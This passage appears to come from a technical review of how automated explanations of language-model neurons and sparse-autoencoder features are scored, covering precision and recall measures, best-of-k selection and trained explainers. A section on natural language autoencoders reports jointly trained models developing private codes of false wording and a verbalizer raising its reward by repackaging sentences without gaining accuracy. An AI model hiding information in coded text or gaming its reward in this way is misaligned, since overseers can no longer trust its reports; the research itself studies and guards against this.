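| Agent | Activation coverage | Boundary rejection | Input score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 84.6% | 72.8% | 78.3% |
| DAFI | 91.6% | 91.2% | 91.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from boundary rejection, so DAFI's explanations seem to omit fewer related triggers. Some of the improvement may come from the agent revising its explanations against the same score.

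Liu and colleagues encountered the same bias towards recall when scoring explanations of a feature's output. Their first score measured only how many of the promoted tokens an explanation covered. Broad explanations could cover them all, so the current version subtracts points for covering suppressed tokens.

### The four measures in FADE

FADE combines clarity with two measures based on natural text and one based on the model's output. For the natural-text measures, researchers draw 500 sentences for each unit, 50 from the most activating and 450 from lower levels. A language model rates each sentence as not expressing the explained concept, partly expressing it or clearly expressing it. Puri and colleagues discard the middle group and compute:

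- **Responsiveness**, which uses the same formula as clarity but compares natural sentences that express the concept with those that don't.
- **Purity**, which ranks the sentences by activation and averages the share that express the concept over successively longer parts of the list. This average precision is close to 1 if nearly all the most activating sentences fit the explanation and the unit responds to nearly every sentence that fits.

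The fourth measure, faithfulness, checks whether changing the unit's activation makes the subject model generate more text about the concept. Puri and colleagues compute it only when clarity and responsiveness are both at least 0.5.

The table applies the first three measures to the "stop" feature, assuming that 30 of the 50 most activating sentences contain "don't stop" and 20 contain "won't stop".

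| Measure | "the word 'stop'" | "'stop' after 'don't'" |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.1 | 1 |
| Responsiveness | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Purity | 0.99 | 0.6 |

Clarity penalises the generic explanation, and purity penalises the narrow one. Purity averages a precision, but it treats the unit as the classifier and the explanation as the truth, so it is closer to recall in the sense used here. It would also drop for the generic explanation if the sample contained many other uses of "stop", but the 450 less active sentences together contain only 0.4 on average. Responsiveness changes little with either error.

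Discarding sentences that only partly fit the explanation makes the test more lenient on vague explanations. If it is unclear whether a sentence uses "stop" emphatically, the rating model can give it the middle rating, and the sentence then doesn't count for or against the explanation.

Puri and colleagues applied FADE to the Llama neuron explanations of Choi and colleagues and found many with high simulation scores but low purity. The 10% with the highest simulation scores had only marginally better clarity and responsiveness than the whole sample, and worse purity. One explanation, with a simulation score of 0.77, described a neuron as responding to names such as "Bryson" and "Brianna". The neuron does respond to such names, but also to "is" in some contexts and to certain patterns in code, and the explanation's purity was close to 0. Narrow explanations, as well as generic ones, can therefore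 have high simulation scores, particularly for neurons with several triggers.

FADE also gives a different picture of large dictionaries from detection and fuzzing. These are the average scores for units in one layer of Gemma-2 2B:

| Units and source of the explanations | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, Puri and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| SAE with 16,000 features, Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
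| SAE with 65,000 features, Puri and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| SAE with 16,000 features, Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| SAE with 65,000 features, Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

Moving to the larger SAE lowers clarity by 0.11 or 0.14 but purity by only 0.03 or 0.04. Overly general explanations would produce this pattern, because features in a larger dictionary are more specific. Puri and colleagues give a similar account, with the example of a feature explained by the token "self". The explanation had a responsiveness of 0.93 and a purity of 0.81 but low clarity, because the feature responds to only some uses of "self".

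The drop is also partly due to Puri and colleagues splitting their text into single sentences, which removed line breaks and indentation. Some features in the larger SAE respond to exactly this formatting, and the explainer wrote incorrect explanations for those features based on unrelated sentences.

### Structured explanations

Boggust and colleagues' structured language can express the accurate explanation of the "stop" feature exactly, as `([:symbol don't:]|[:symbol won't:])[:symbol stop:]`. To test whether an explainer that has to use this language finds the right conditions more often, the team compared it with two methods that write explanations in ordinary English. They used 100 features per layer from three sets of SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma-2 2B, and GPT-4o mini wrote and scored all the explanations.

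The structured explanations scored about as well as the English ones. The statistical support is strongest for clarity, where they were no more than 5% worse in any of the three sets, and better than explanations written with OpenAI's original prompt in all three. For detection, the team could establish only on GPT-2 that they were no worse than the English ones. The language therefore doesn't fix overly general explanations, but it does make explanations shorter, with a median of 41 characters against 55 and 139 for the two English methods. It also makes them more consistent. When the explainer saw different samples of a feature's activating texts, it wrote an identical explanation 34% of the time, compared with 12% and 0% for the English methods.

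The team also ran what was effectively a generation-based test with people. Twenty-four AI experts read explanations of GPT-2 features and, for each feature, wrote three phrases that should activate it and one near miss that should not. The score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the activation on the near miss. An explanation that was too broad would lead people to write phrases that don't activate the feature, and one that was too narrow could lead them to choose a near miss that does.

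Structured explanations did at least as well as English ones on 9 of the 12 features. For a feature that responds to times followed by "p.m.", everyone who saw the structured version included "p.m.", while one reader of the English version wrote an evening time without it. However, Boggust and colleagues chose features for which both explanations were accurate, so the results are evidence about how well people understand good explanations, not about which method produces fewer bad ones.

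### Human raters beyond the top activations

Ratings of only the most activating inputs measure recall alone. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead used raters to help estimate the correlation between an explanation and a neuron's activations over a whole dataset, for neurons in image models. In each task, raters saw an explanation and 15 images and selected the images that showed the concept.

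Labelling every image would be far too expensive. An earlier version of the work, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), puts the cost at about $600 for a single explanation with three raters per image. The researchers reduced it with importance sampling. Let āᵢ be the neuron's activation on image i and c̄ᵢ the label for whether the image shows the concept, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correlation over N images is the average of the products:

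ρ = (1/N) Σᵢ āᵢ c̄ᵢ

Researchers can draw image i with probability qᵢ, rather than uniformly, and multiply its product āᵢ c̄ᵢ by 1/(N qᵢ). If they know the means and standard deviations used for rescaling, the estimate is still right on average, and it varies least when qᵢ is proportional to |āᵢ c̄ᵢ|. Raters then mostly see images that activate the neuron strongly and show the concept. The labels are unknown before the study, so researchers set the sampling probabilities using estimates from SigLIP, an image-and-text model that takes little compute to run.

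The other difficulty is that the raters gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time. For a concept that appears in one image in 1,000, such errors would produce far more false positives than true positives. The researchers therefore combined the ratings using Bayes' rule, which accounts for how unlikely the concept was to begin with. An evaluation with 180 images and three raters per image cost about $2.20. In a test with known answers, the estimated correlation was off by 20% to 25% on average.

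The best method's explanations had an average correlation of only about 0.2. Oikarinen and colleagues found that recent methods based on language models did no better than simpler ones, partly because they used only highly activating images and produced explanations that were too specific. Using a measure that penalises both overly general and overly specific explanations therefore revealed a problem with overly specific ones, at least for neurons in image models.

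For rare SAE features, researchers would have to change the sampling formula so that it also selects texts that seem to fit the explanation, whether or not they activate the feature. In the "stop" example, texts such as "bus stop" have almost no activation, so |āᵢ c̄ᵢ| is small and the current formula rarely selects them. Even with perfect guesses about which texts contain "stop", only about 15% of 180-text samples would include a text like these. The other samples would badly underestimate how common the word is, so the explanation "the word 'stop'" would get a correlation of about 1 instead of 0.32.

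### What each repair misses and costs

The costs in the table are rough and come from different models and years.

| Repair | What it tends to miss | Cost per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation or F1 on weighted random text | false alarms too rare to appear in the sample | $0.24 for 11,000 texts |
| Detection with hard negatives | false alarms unlike the chosen negatives | about $0.01, plus the search |
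| Clarity | triggers the explanation leaves out | about $0.03 for all FADE measures |
| Purity | generic explanations of rare features | included in the above |
| Coverage and boundary rejection | triggers the prompt-writing model does not think of | 0.76 million tokens, including writing the explanation |
| Human raters with importance sampling | false alarms for very rare features | $2.20 |

Most of these gaps can be filled inexpensively by combining clarity, which estimates precision, with the acceptance rate on activating texts in an ordinary detection test, which estimates recall. For the "stop" feature, the generic explanation has an estimated precision of 0.1 and recall of 1, and the narrow one has a precision of 1 and recall of 0.6. The harmonic means are 0.18 and 0.75, the same as the F1 scores on all million texts, but they cost only a few cents to compute because a model doesn't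 have to judge every text. The match is this close only if the generated texts activate the feature as often as natural texts that fit the explanation. Researchers could check this on a sample of explanations by searching real text for matches.

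## What happens when explanations are selected or trained to score well

Researchers were selecting explanations by score before most of these repairs existed, and their results are the best evidence on what selection does. A higher score after selection is weak evidence by itself that the explanations improved, because the best of 25 explanations would score well above average even if the scores were random. To tell whether they improved, we need to know what the researchers changed to raise the score, how many options they searched, and whether a measure not used in the search also rose.

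### Changing the unit to fit the explanation

Bills and colleagues got higher scores from the revision loop described earlier, in which GPT-4 corrects its explanations using invented counterexamples. This seems a fairly safe way to raise scores, because the revisions use information that the scores mostly don't reflect. In the "stop" example, the accurate explanation is ten times as precise as "the word 'stop'" but might get the same top-and-random score. The explanations may therefore have improved more than their scores did. The team also raised scores by training subject models with different activation functions, which presumably made the neurons themselves easier to describe.

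Leo Gao's direction-finding experiment optimised the unit directly. A direction here is a weighted combination of a layer's neurons. If xᵢ is the list of the neurons' activations on token i and w is the list of weights, the direction's activation is w · xᵢ. Atkinson and Feucht describe a search that starts from random weights and repeats two steps:

1. GPT-4 explains the direction and simulates its activations sᵢ from the explanation.
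2. Holding the sᵢ fixed, the researchers adjust w in small steps to raise the correlation between w · xᵢ and sᵢ.

In layer 10, the directions reached an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons.

The second step uses ordinary linear regression to find the weighted combination that correlates best with a fixed list of numbers, so it fits the unit to the explanation. Suppose a direction responds to "don't stop" and GPT-4 explains it as "the word 'stop'". The regression then shifts the weights towards every use of "stop", and the generic explanation becomes accurate. The higher score is justified, but GPT-4 has not become any better at explaining the original direction.

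The result is good evidence that the layer contains directions GPT-4 can describe, but weaker evidence that GPT-2 XL uses them, because regression can pick up information that plays no part in the model's predictions. GPT-2 XL also has 6,400 neurons per layer, and with that many weights a regression can match almost any simulated activations on a few thousand tokens. High scores therefore mean little unless they are measured on text that wasn't used to fit the regression.

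### Keeping the best of 25 candidates

Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, left the neurons alone and searched over explanations. They varied the prompt to get different candidates, giving the explainer 10 to 20 activating texts and a different worked example each time. They then computed each candidate's simulation score on 20 highly activating texts and 5 random ones. These are the five candidates for the neuron mentioned in the first section, slightly shortened:

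| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" | 0.86 |
| tokens with certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| stability, reliability, or questions about quality | 0.08 |
| delimited terms, especially technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| terms related to technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |

The vaguest candidates came last. The one about "delimited terms" seems to describe the marks that the pipeline puts around active tokens. The candidate about stability is more wrong than vague, since the explainer apparently took "stab" for part of "stable". The example is only weak evidence against the claim that simulation rewards vagueness, because it is one neuron with a clear spelling pattern and none of its candidates is vague in the way that "'stop' used emphatically" is, which names the right token but leaves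 the condition open.

Averaged over 2,000 neurons, the best candidate's score followed a power law in the number of candidates, k. A curve fitted to k up to 25 correctly predicted the scores for k up to 50. Most of the gain came from the first few candidates. After GPT-4o-mini was trained on its own best-of-50 explanations, the best of 50 candidates scored as well as the best of 150 from the original model. Training Llama 3.1 8B on the trained GPT-4o-mini's best explanations raised scores slightly further. Labelling every neuron in the subject model cost about $21,000.

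The best of k scores rises with k whatever the scores measure, so a smooth curve like this is not evidence of accuracy. Rescoring the winning explanations on new text is a more useful check. If the candidates for a neuron were equally good and their scores differed only by noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of 25 would score about 0.2 above the average, and that advantage would vanish on new text. On 100 neurons, Choi and colleagues' winners lost only 0.04. So selection mostly found explanations that predict the neuron better, at least on texts of the same kind.

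The new texts were again 20 highly activating ones and 5 random ones, so this check can miss the same errors as the original score. Independent evidence on precision is less encouraging. Puri and colleagues found that the labels with the highest simulation scores had only marginally better clarity than the rest. Choi and colleagues found "bible" neurons that were active on text with nothing biblical in it, and concluded that steering a model requires precise descriptions and a score that measures precision. These problems remained after selection, but without a comparison of the selected and rejected explanations, we can't tell whether selection reduced the problems or made them worse.

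Selection also changes which prompts score well. Asking the explainer to reason step by step lowered the scores, and Choi and colleagues suspect this was because the candidates became less varied. When only the best candidate counts, a prompt that produces a few excellent explanations and many poor ones can beat one that produces consistently decent ones. A prompt tuned this way may therefore work poorly for a researcher who generates only one explanation per unit.

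### When the simulator learns from the explainer

Prompting a large model to simulate every candidate explanation was too slow, so Choi and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B as a simulator. They first trained it to predict neurons' true activations from randomly chosen candidates. They then used this simulator to pick the best candidates for new neurons and trained another simulator on those.

This creates a risk that a prompted simulator doesn't have. A model trained this way learns what neurons usually do when the explainer describes them in certain words, which may differ from what the words mean. Suppose the explainer often writes "the word 'stop'" for neurons that respond only after a negation. A literal simulator using this explanation scores 0.63 on the earlier example text, "They won't stop at the stop". A trained one could learn to predict a low activation for the second "stop" and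 score 0.97. The explanation would be just as generic and would still mislead a person reading it.

Choi and colleagues' comparison with a human expert allows a partial check. The expert, one of the researchers, had scored best of four people in a trial. With access to the trained simulator's scores, the expert described 100 neurons in six hours, writing roughly three descriptions for each. The team kept the best-scoring description from each source and tested it on new text with two simulators.

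| Simulator | Automated | Human | Neurons where the automated description won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, prompted only | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

The automated descriptions score 11% or 12% higher than the human ones under both simulators. If the trained simulator had learned conventions specific to the explainer, the lead should have been smaller under the other simulator. The human descriptions also gained almost as much from the trained simulator (0.21) as the automated ones did (0.23). The ranking therefore doesn't seem to depend on the explainer and simulator adapting to each other. The score of 0.61 is harder to interpret, because the trained simulator may have learned general patterns in how neurons activate, which would help it with descriptions from any source.

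The explainer had 25 attempts per neuron and the expert had three, which makes the explainer's lead less impressive. The wording of a description can also matter more than its idea. For one neuron, both descriptions named reinforcement learning but listed different examples, and they scored 0.83 and 0.74. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a trained simulator could come to favour descriptions that people find harder to understand. They suggest training it on activations that people predict from the descriptions.

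### Explainers trained on existing labels

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained explainers that never see activating texts. The explainer receives an SAE feature's direction, inserted into the prompt as if it were a word, and learns to write the feature's Neuronpedia label. The team tested the explainers on 1,550 Llama 3.1 8B features held out of training. They measured the simulation score and had a language model judge how closely each explanation agreed with the Neuronpedia label. Both measures are out of 100 here.

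| Source of the explanations | Agreement with label | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, all weights trained | 76.2 | 45.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, small added matrices trained | 76.0 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, all weights trained | 77.1 | 42.7 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained, best of five settings | 40.1 | 36.4 |
| The Neuronpedia labels themselves | 100 | 43.3 |

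Two of these explainers scored higher than the labels they were trained to imitate. This can happen if the labels contain many unrelated mistakes, because a model trained on thousands of labels learns the general pattern rather than the individual mistakes. Li and colleagues' error analysis supports this. Of 100 explanations that the judge scored 0, they attributed about 44% to a bad label, 18% to the rarity of the feature, 11% to the judge, and only about 27% to plain errors by the explainer. In one case of a bad label, the feature was active on phrases like "rather than". The label mentioned computational processes, while the explainer correctly described comparisons and contrasts.

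Adaptation could also explain some of the lead, which is only about two points. Li and colleagues also trained their simulator on Neuronpedia labels, so it may have learned what the labels' stock phrases usually go with, and an explainer that writes those phrases would score higher. Scoring the same explanations with a simulator that had never seen the labels, as Choi and colleagues did, would help separate the two causes.

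The judge cannot settle the matter because it treats the labels as correct. It is also lenient about breadth. One worked example in its prompt gives full marks to "Shakespeare's plays" when the label is "works by Shakespeare", and another gives the second-highest mark to jazz musicians and concerts when the label is music. By that standard, "the word 'stop'" would probably pass as a match for the accurate explanation. The simulation and judge scores also rank the methods differently. The Instruct model's explanations match the labels best but score below them on simulation, and the untrained model scores higher than the nearest-label method on simulation but much lower with the judge.

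In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) also trained explainers on Neuronpedia labels, but first used a language model to filter the labels for specificity and support from the activating texts. Their largest explainer, built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, agreed with 56.1% of the labels in a strictly filtered test set of 1,000 features. Meng and colleagues point out that agreement doesn't establish that an explanation is correct. If the labels that pass the filter tend to be slightly too broad, an explainer that learns to write slightly too broad explanations will agree with them more often.

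None of these explainers was trained on scores of its own explanations, so they are a weak test of Goodhart's law. Their results are mainly a reason to be careful about which independent measure to use.

### Rewarding the highest activation

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, did train an explainer on a score, and a generation-based one. They began with a model that had learned to write Neuronpedia labels from feature directions, much like Li and colleagues' explainers. The training then went as follows:

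1. The explainer writes six candidate explanations for a feature.
2. Another model writes four short texts from each candidate, and the researchers run the subject model on them.
3. A candidate's reward is the highest activation that the feature reaches on any token of the four texts.
4. The candidate with the highest reward becomes the preferred answer. The rejected answer is the best of those that scored at least 15% lower, or the worst candidate if there are none.
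5. Direct preference optimisation, a standard training method, makes the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

The team then repeated the process with candidates from the improved explainer.

The reward should discourage generic explanations, but it doesn't increase when an explanation covers everything that activates the feature. For the version of the "stop" feature with an activation of 4 on "don't stop" and 2 on "won't stop", the narrow explanation, "'stop' after 'don't'", always scores 4. The accurate one scores 4 unless all four texts use "won't stop", for an average of about 3.9 if the writer uses the two phrases equally often. "The word 'stop'" averages about 1.1 if one text in ten contains either phrase. The pressure towards narrowness is therefore slight here, much weaker than with SASC's average, but the accurate explanation can never score higher than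 the narrow one. Real activations vary more from text to text, so exact ties would be rarer. The reward also penalizes moderately generic explanations only lightly, because one whose texts fully activate the feature half the time would get the top reward in 94% of cases.

The best-known example from He and colleagues involves a Gemma 2 9B feature that Neuronpedia explains as coding syntax related to web development. Their explainer's output describes the feature as referring to the Dart programming language and lists a library, a file, a class and two concepts. A sentence containing all of these terms produced an activation of 135.5, whereas the highest activation in Neuronpedia's stored examples was 80.6. The text written from Neuronpedia's explanation produced 0, so the new explanation is clearly better on this test. Exceeding the natural maximum indicates that the listed terms are strong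 triggers in combination, but it is not evidence of even greater accuracy, because ordinary Dart code may activate the feature with only one of those terms.

In the second example, about film titles containing "Hates", the activation was 12.4 and the stored maximum was 3.0. A gap this large also affects the test of "generative accuracy", which is the share of ten new sentences whose activation exceeds half the stored maximum. Here, a sentence would count as a success with an activation just above 1.5, about an eighth of what the feature can reach.

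The table gives results for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, except for the last row, where three people each judged explanations of 50 features.

| Measure | Neuronpedia default | Neuronpedia with GPT-5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative accuracy | 33.9% | 54.5% | 58.4% |
| Input score | 49.0% | 63.3% | 68.0% |
| Output score | 69.3% | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Human choices correct, out of 50 | 31.0 | 37.3 | 43.7 |

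The rise in generative accuracy is unsurprising because this metric is close to the reward. The input score is the sentence test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, but He and colleagues' prompt makes it easy for narrow explanations to score well. Under that prompt, the activating sentences need not include every group, and the other sentences should be completely unrelated to the explanation. Unrelated sentences, such as ones about gardening, cannot reveal that the feature also responds to "won't stop".

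The last two measures are more independent. The output score has little to do with the reward, because a judge has to recognise text that the model produced with the feature amplified. The gain over Neuronpedia's default is probably real, though its uncertainty range runs from 0.7 to 12.7 points. In the human test, people used an explanation to choose between a text that strongly activates the feature and a similar one that does not activate it at all. This is a good way to detect generic explanations such as "the word 'stop'", which doesn't help people choose between "won't stop" and "bus stop". SAEExplainer's lead over the default labels is large, but its lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose explanations scored 40.7, could be due to chance because the test covered only 50 features.

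The human test is less able to detect explanations that are too narrow. Someone who reads "'stop' after 'don't'" would probably still choose "won't stop" over "bus stop" as the closer match, and the activating texts all come from the top of the feature's range. He and colleagues also found that their explainer gives similar explanations to unrelated features much less often than Neuronpedia does (3.7% of the most dissimilar pairs, compared with 15.9%). But this overlap would fall whether the explanations were more accurate or just narrower.

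Training on this reward therefore improved at least two measures that it did not directly target, and the improvement was more than an artefact of the reward. Stronger selection may improve one measure at the expense of another. When He and colleagues increased the number of candidates per feature from 2 to 6 to 10 on another layer of Gemma 2 9B, generative accuracy rose at each step while the output score fell. They conclude that selecting for maximum activation narrows the meaning of the explanations, and they settled on six candidates as a compromise.

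Goodhart's law predicts this pattern, but the evidence is thin. It comes from three settings on one layer, and He and colleagues describe the changes as small. On a different layer, the output score had a standard deviation of 1.8 points across training runs that differed only in random seed. The output score also concerns the feature's effect, so its fall is only indirect evidence that the explanations cover fewer activating texts. The acceptance rate on activating texts in an ordinary detection test would measure this coverage directly.

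SAGE, Liu and colleagues' baseline agent, gets similar feedback without training. It proposes an explanation, tests it on activations, and revises it. Its low boundary rejection in their comparison suggests that many of its explanations were too narrow. The comparison covers only finished explanations, so it is unclear whether the revisions caused this.

### Training text to rebuild activations

A related method gives clearer evidence that a score can rise without accuracy improving. In 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which describe the model's whole internal state at one token instead of a single unit. One model, the verbalizer, turns the state, a list of numbers, into text, and another, the reconstructor, turns the text back into a list of numbers. Training rewards the pair when the new list points in nearly the same direction as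 the original. The researchers warned that nothing in this objective requires the text to be true, but users still treat the reconstruction score as the main sign of quality.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested which claims in the text the score depends on. For a text z containing a claim c, the test changes only that claim to a false alternative and measures the drop

Δr(c) = r(z) − r(z with c changed)

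where r is the reconstruction score, scaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto calls a claim grounded if the drop exceeds a small threshold. On a published autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B, the texts scored 0.84 on average, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded. The score survived paraphrasing and collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so the general topic seems to carry most of it.

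The 2% is a lower bound, because the test is not very sensitive. In a control with a topic the state was known to contain, the test succeeded only 28% of the time. If it misses grounded claims at the same rate, the true share is closer to 8%, which is still low for texts that score 0.84.

Dingeto then trained the verbalizer to make more grounded claims, first by keeping its best outputs and then by reinforcement learning. Both methods raised the reward, but the separate claim-by-claim test showed no improvement at any threshold. The verbalizer had merged and repackaged its sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted. This is the most direct evidence of a Goodhart effect in this area, although the test was insensitive and could have missed a small improvement.

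In a second experiment, Dingeto examined Atkinson and Feucht's worry about hidden messages by training small autoencoders on synthetic stories and marketplace scenes, where the true content of every state is known. In all five runs with standard training, the explainer and reconstructor developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstructor relied on. With an independently trained reconstructor, the share of coded claims that mattered to the score fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims kept their effect, so the independent reconstructor was not simply worse at reconstruction.

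These texts describe states rather than units, so the results apply to neuron and feature explanations only by analogy. The analogy is closest for Choi and colleagues' pipeline, where the simulator learned from the explainer's text and the explainer then learned from the explanations that scored best with the simulator. Choi and colleagues trained the two models in a few separate stages, whereas Dingeto's pairs trained together throughout. Choi and colleagues' descriptions still scored higher than the human ones under a different simulator, but anyone who repeats their stages many times should also repeat that check with an outside simulator.

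### The missing experiment on detection and fuzzing

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that selects or trains explanations for high detection or fuzzing scores and measures precision separately, even though researchers widely use these scores for SAE features. The nearest work is by Ma and colleagues, who refine explanations through a branching search and test them on similar non-activating sentences. They aimed to fix the score and the explanations together, so their work doesn't show what selecting on the ordinary score would do. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent had access to its detection and fuzzing scores, but its average scores were lower than those from delphi's single attempt, so there was little successful optimisation to study.

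In the "stop" example, suppose the explainer writes the accurate explanation 20% of the time, "the word 'stop'" 40% of the time, and "'stop' after 'don't'" 40% of the time. Ordinary detection reliably scores the narrow explanation lower, at 0.8, but doesn't distinguish between the other two, so the choice between them is random. The table shows the average result of keeping the candidate with the highest detection score. The last column shows the result if half of the non-activating texts are hard negatives, assuming those scores are exact. Precision, recall and F1 are calculated over all million texts.

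| Candidates | Detection score | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| very many | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

With random negatives, selection raises the score and makes the explanations worse, because it removes the narrow ones and keeps the generic ones. With hard negatives, the same amount of selection makes them much better. The first result depends on the mix of candidates. If the explainer wrote the accurate explanation 40% of the time, the generic one 10% and the narrow one 50%, selection with random negatives would raise F1 slightly, from 0.79 to 0.84. Whether selecting by detection score helps or harms therefore depends on what real explainers write, which we can't determine by arithmetic.

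A few changes to Delisle and Tan's set-up would be enough to answer this question. They drew the explainer's examples and the test texts from separate sets of articles, with about 500,000 tokens in each. In the missing experiment, one model could write 64 explanations for each of 300 features, and another could score them by detection with random negatives. The researchers would keep the highest-scoring explanation out of 1, 4, 16 and 64, and have a third model apply the selected explanations to new text. They would measure recall on natural texts that activate the feature, drawn from the whole activation range. To measure precision, they would search for natural texts that fit each explanation, whether or not those texts activate the feature. At the token counts and price mentioned earlier, the selection step would cost less than $100.

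The researchers should also repeat the selection with hard negatives. If precision fell with more candidates only when the negatives were random, the cause would be the lack of near misses in the test, and better test texts would fix the problem. If the selected explanations scored well with the original scorer but not with the third model, even on the same texts, selection would be favoring explanations that suit the original scorer's quirks, and adding harder texts would not be enough.
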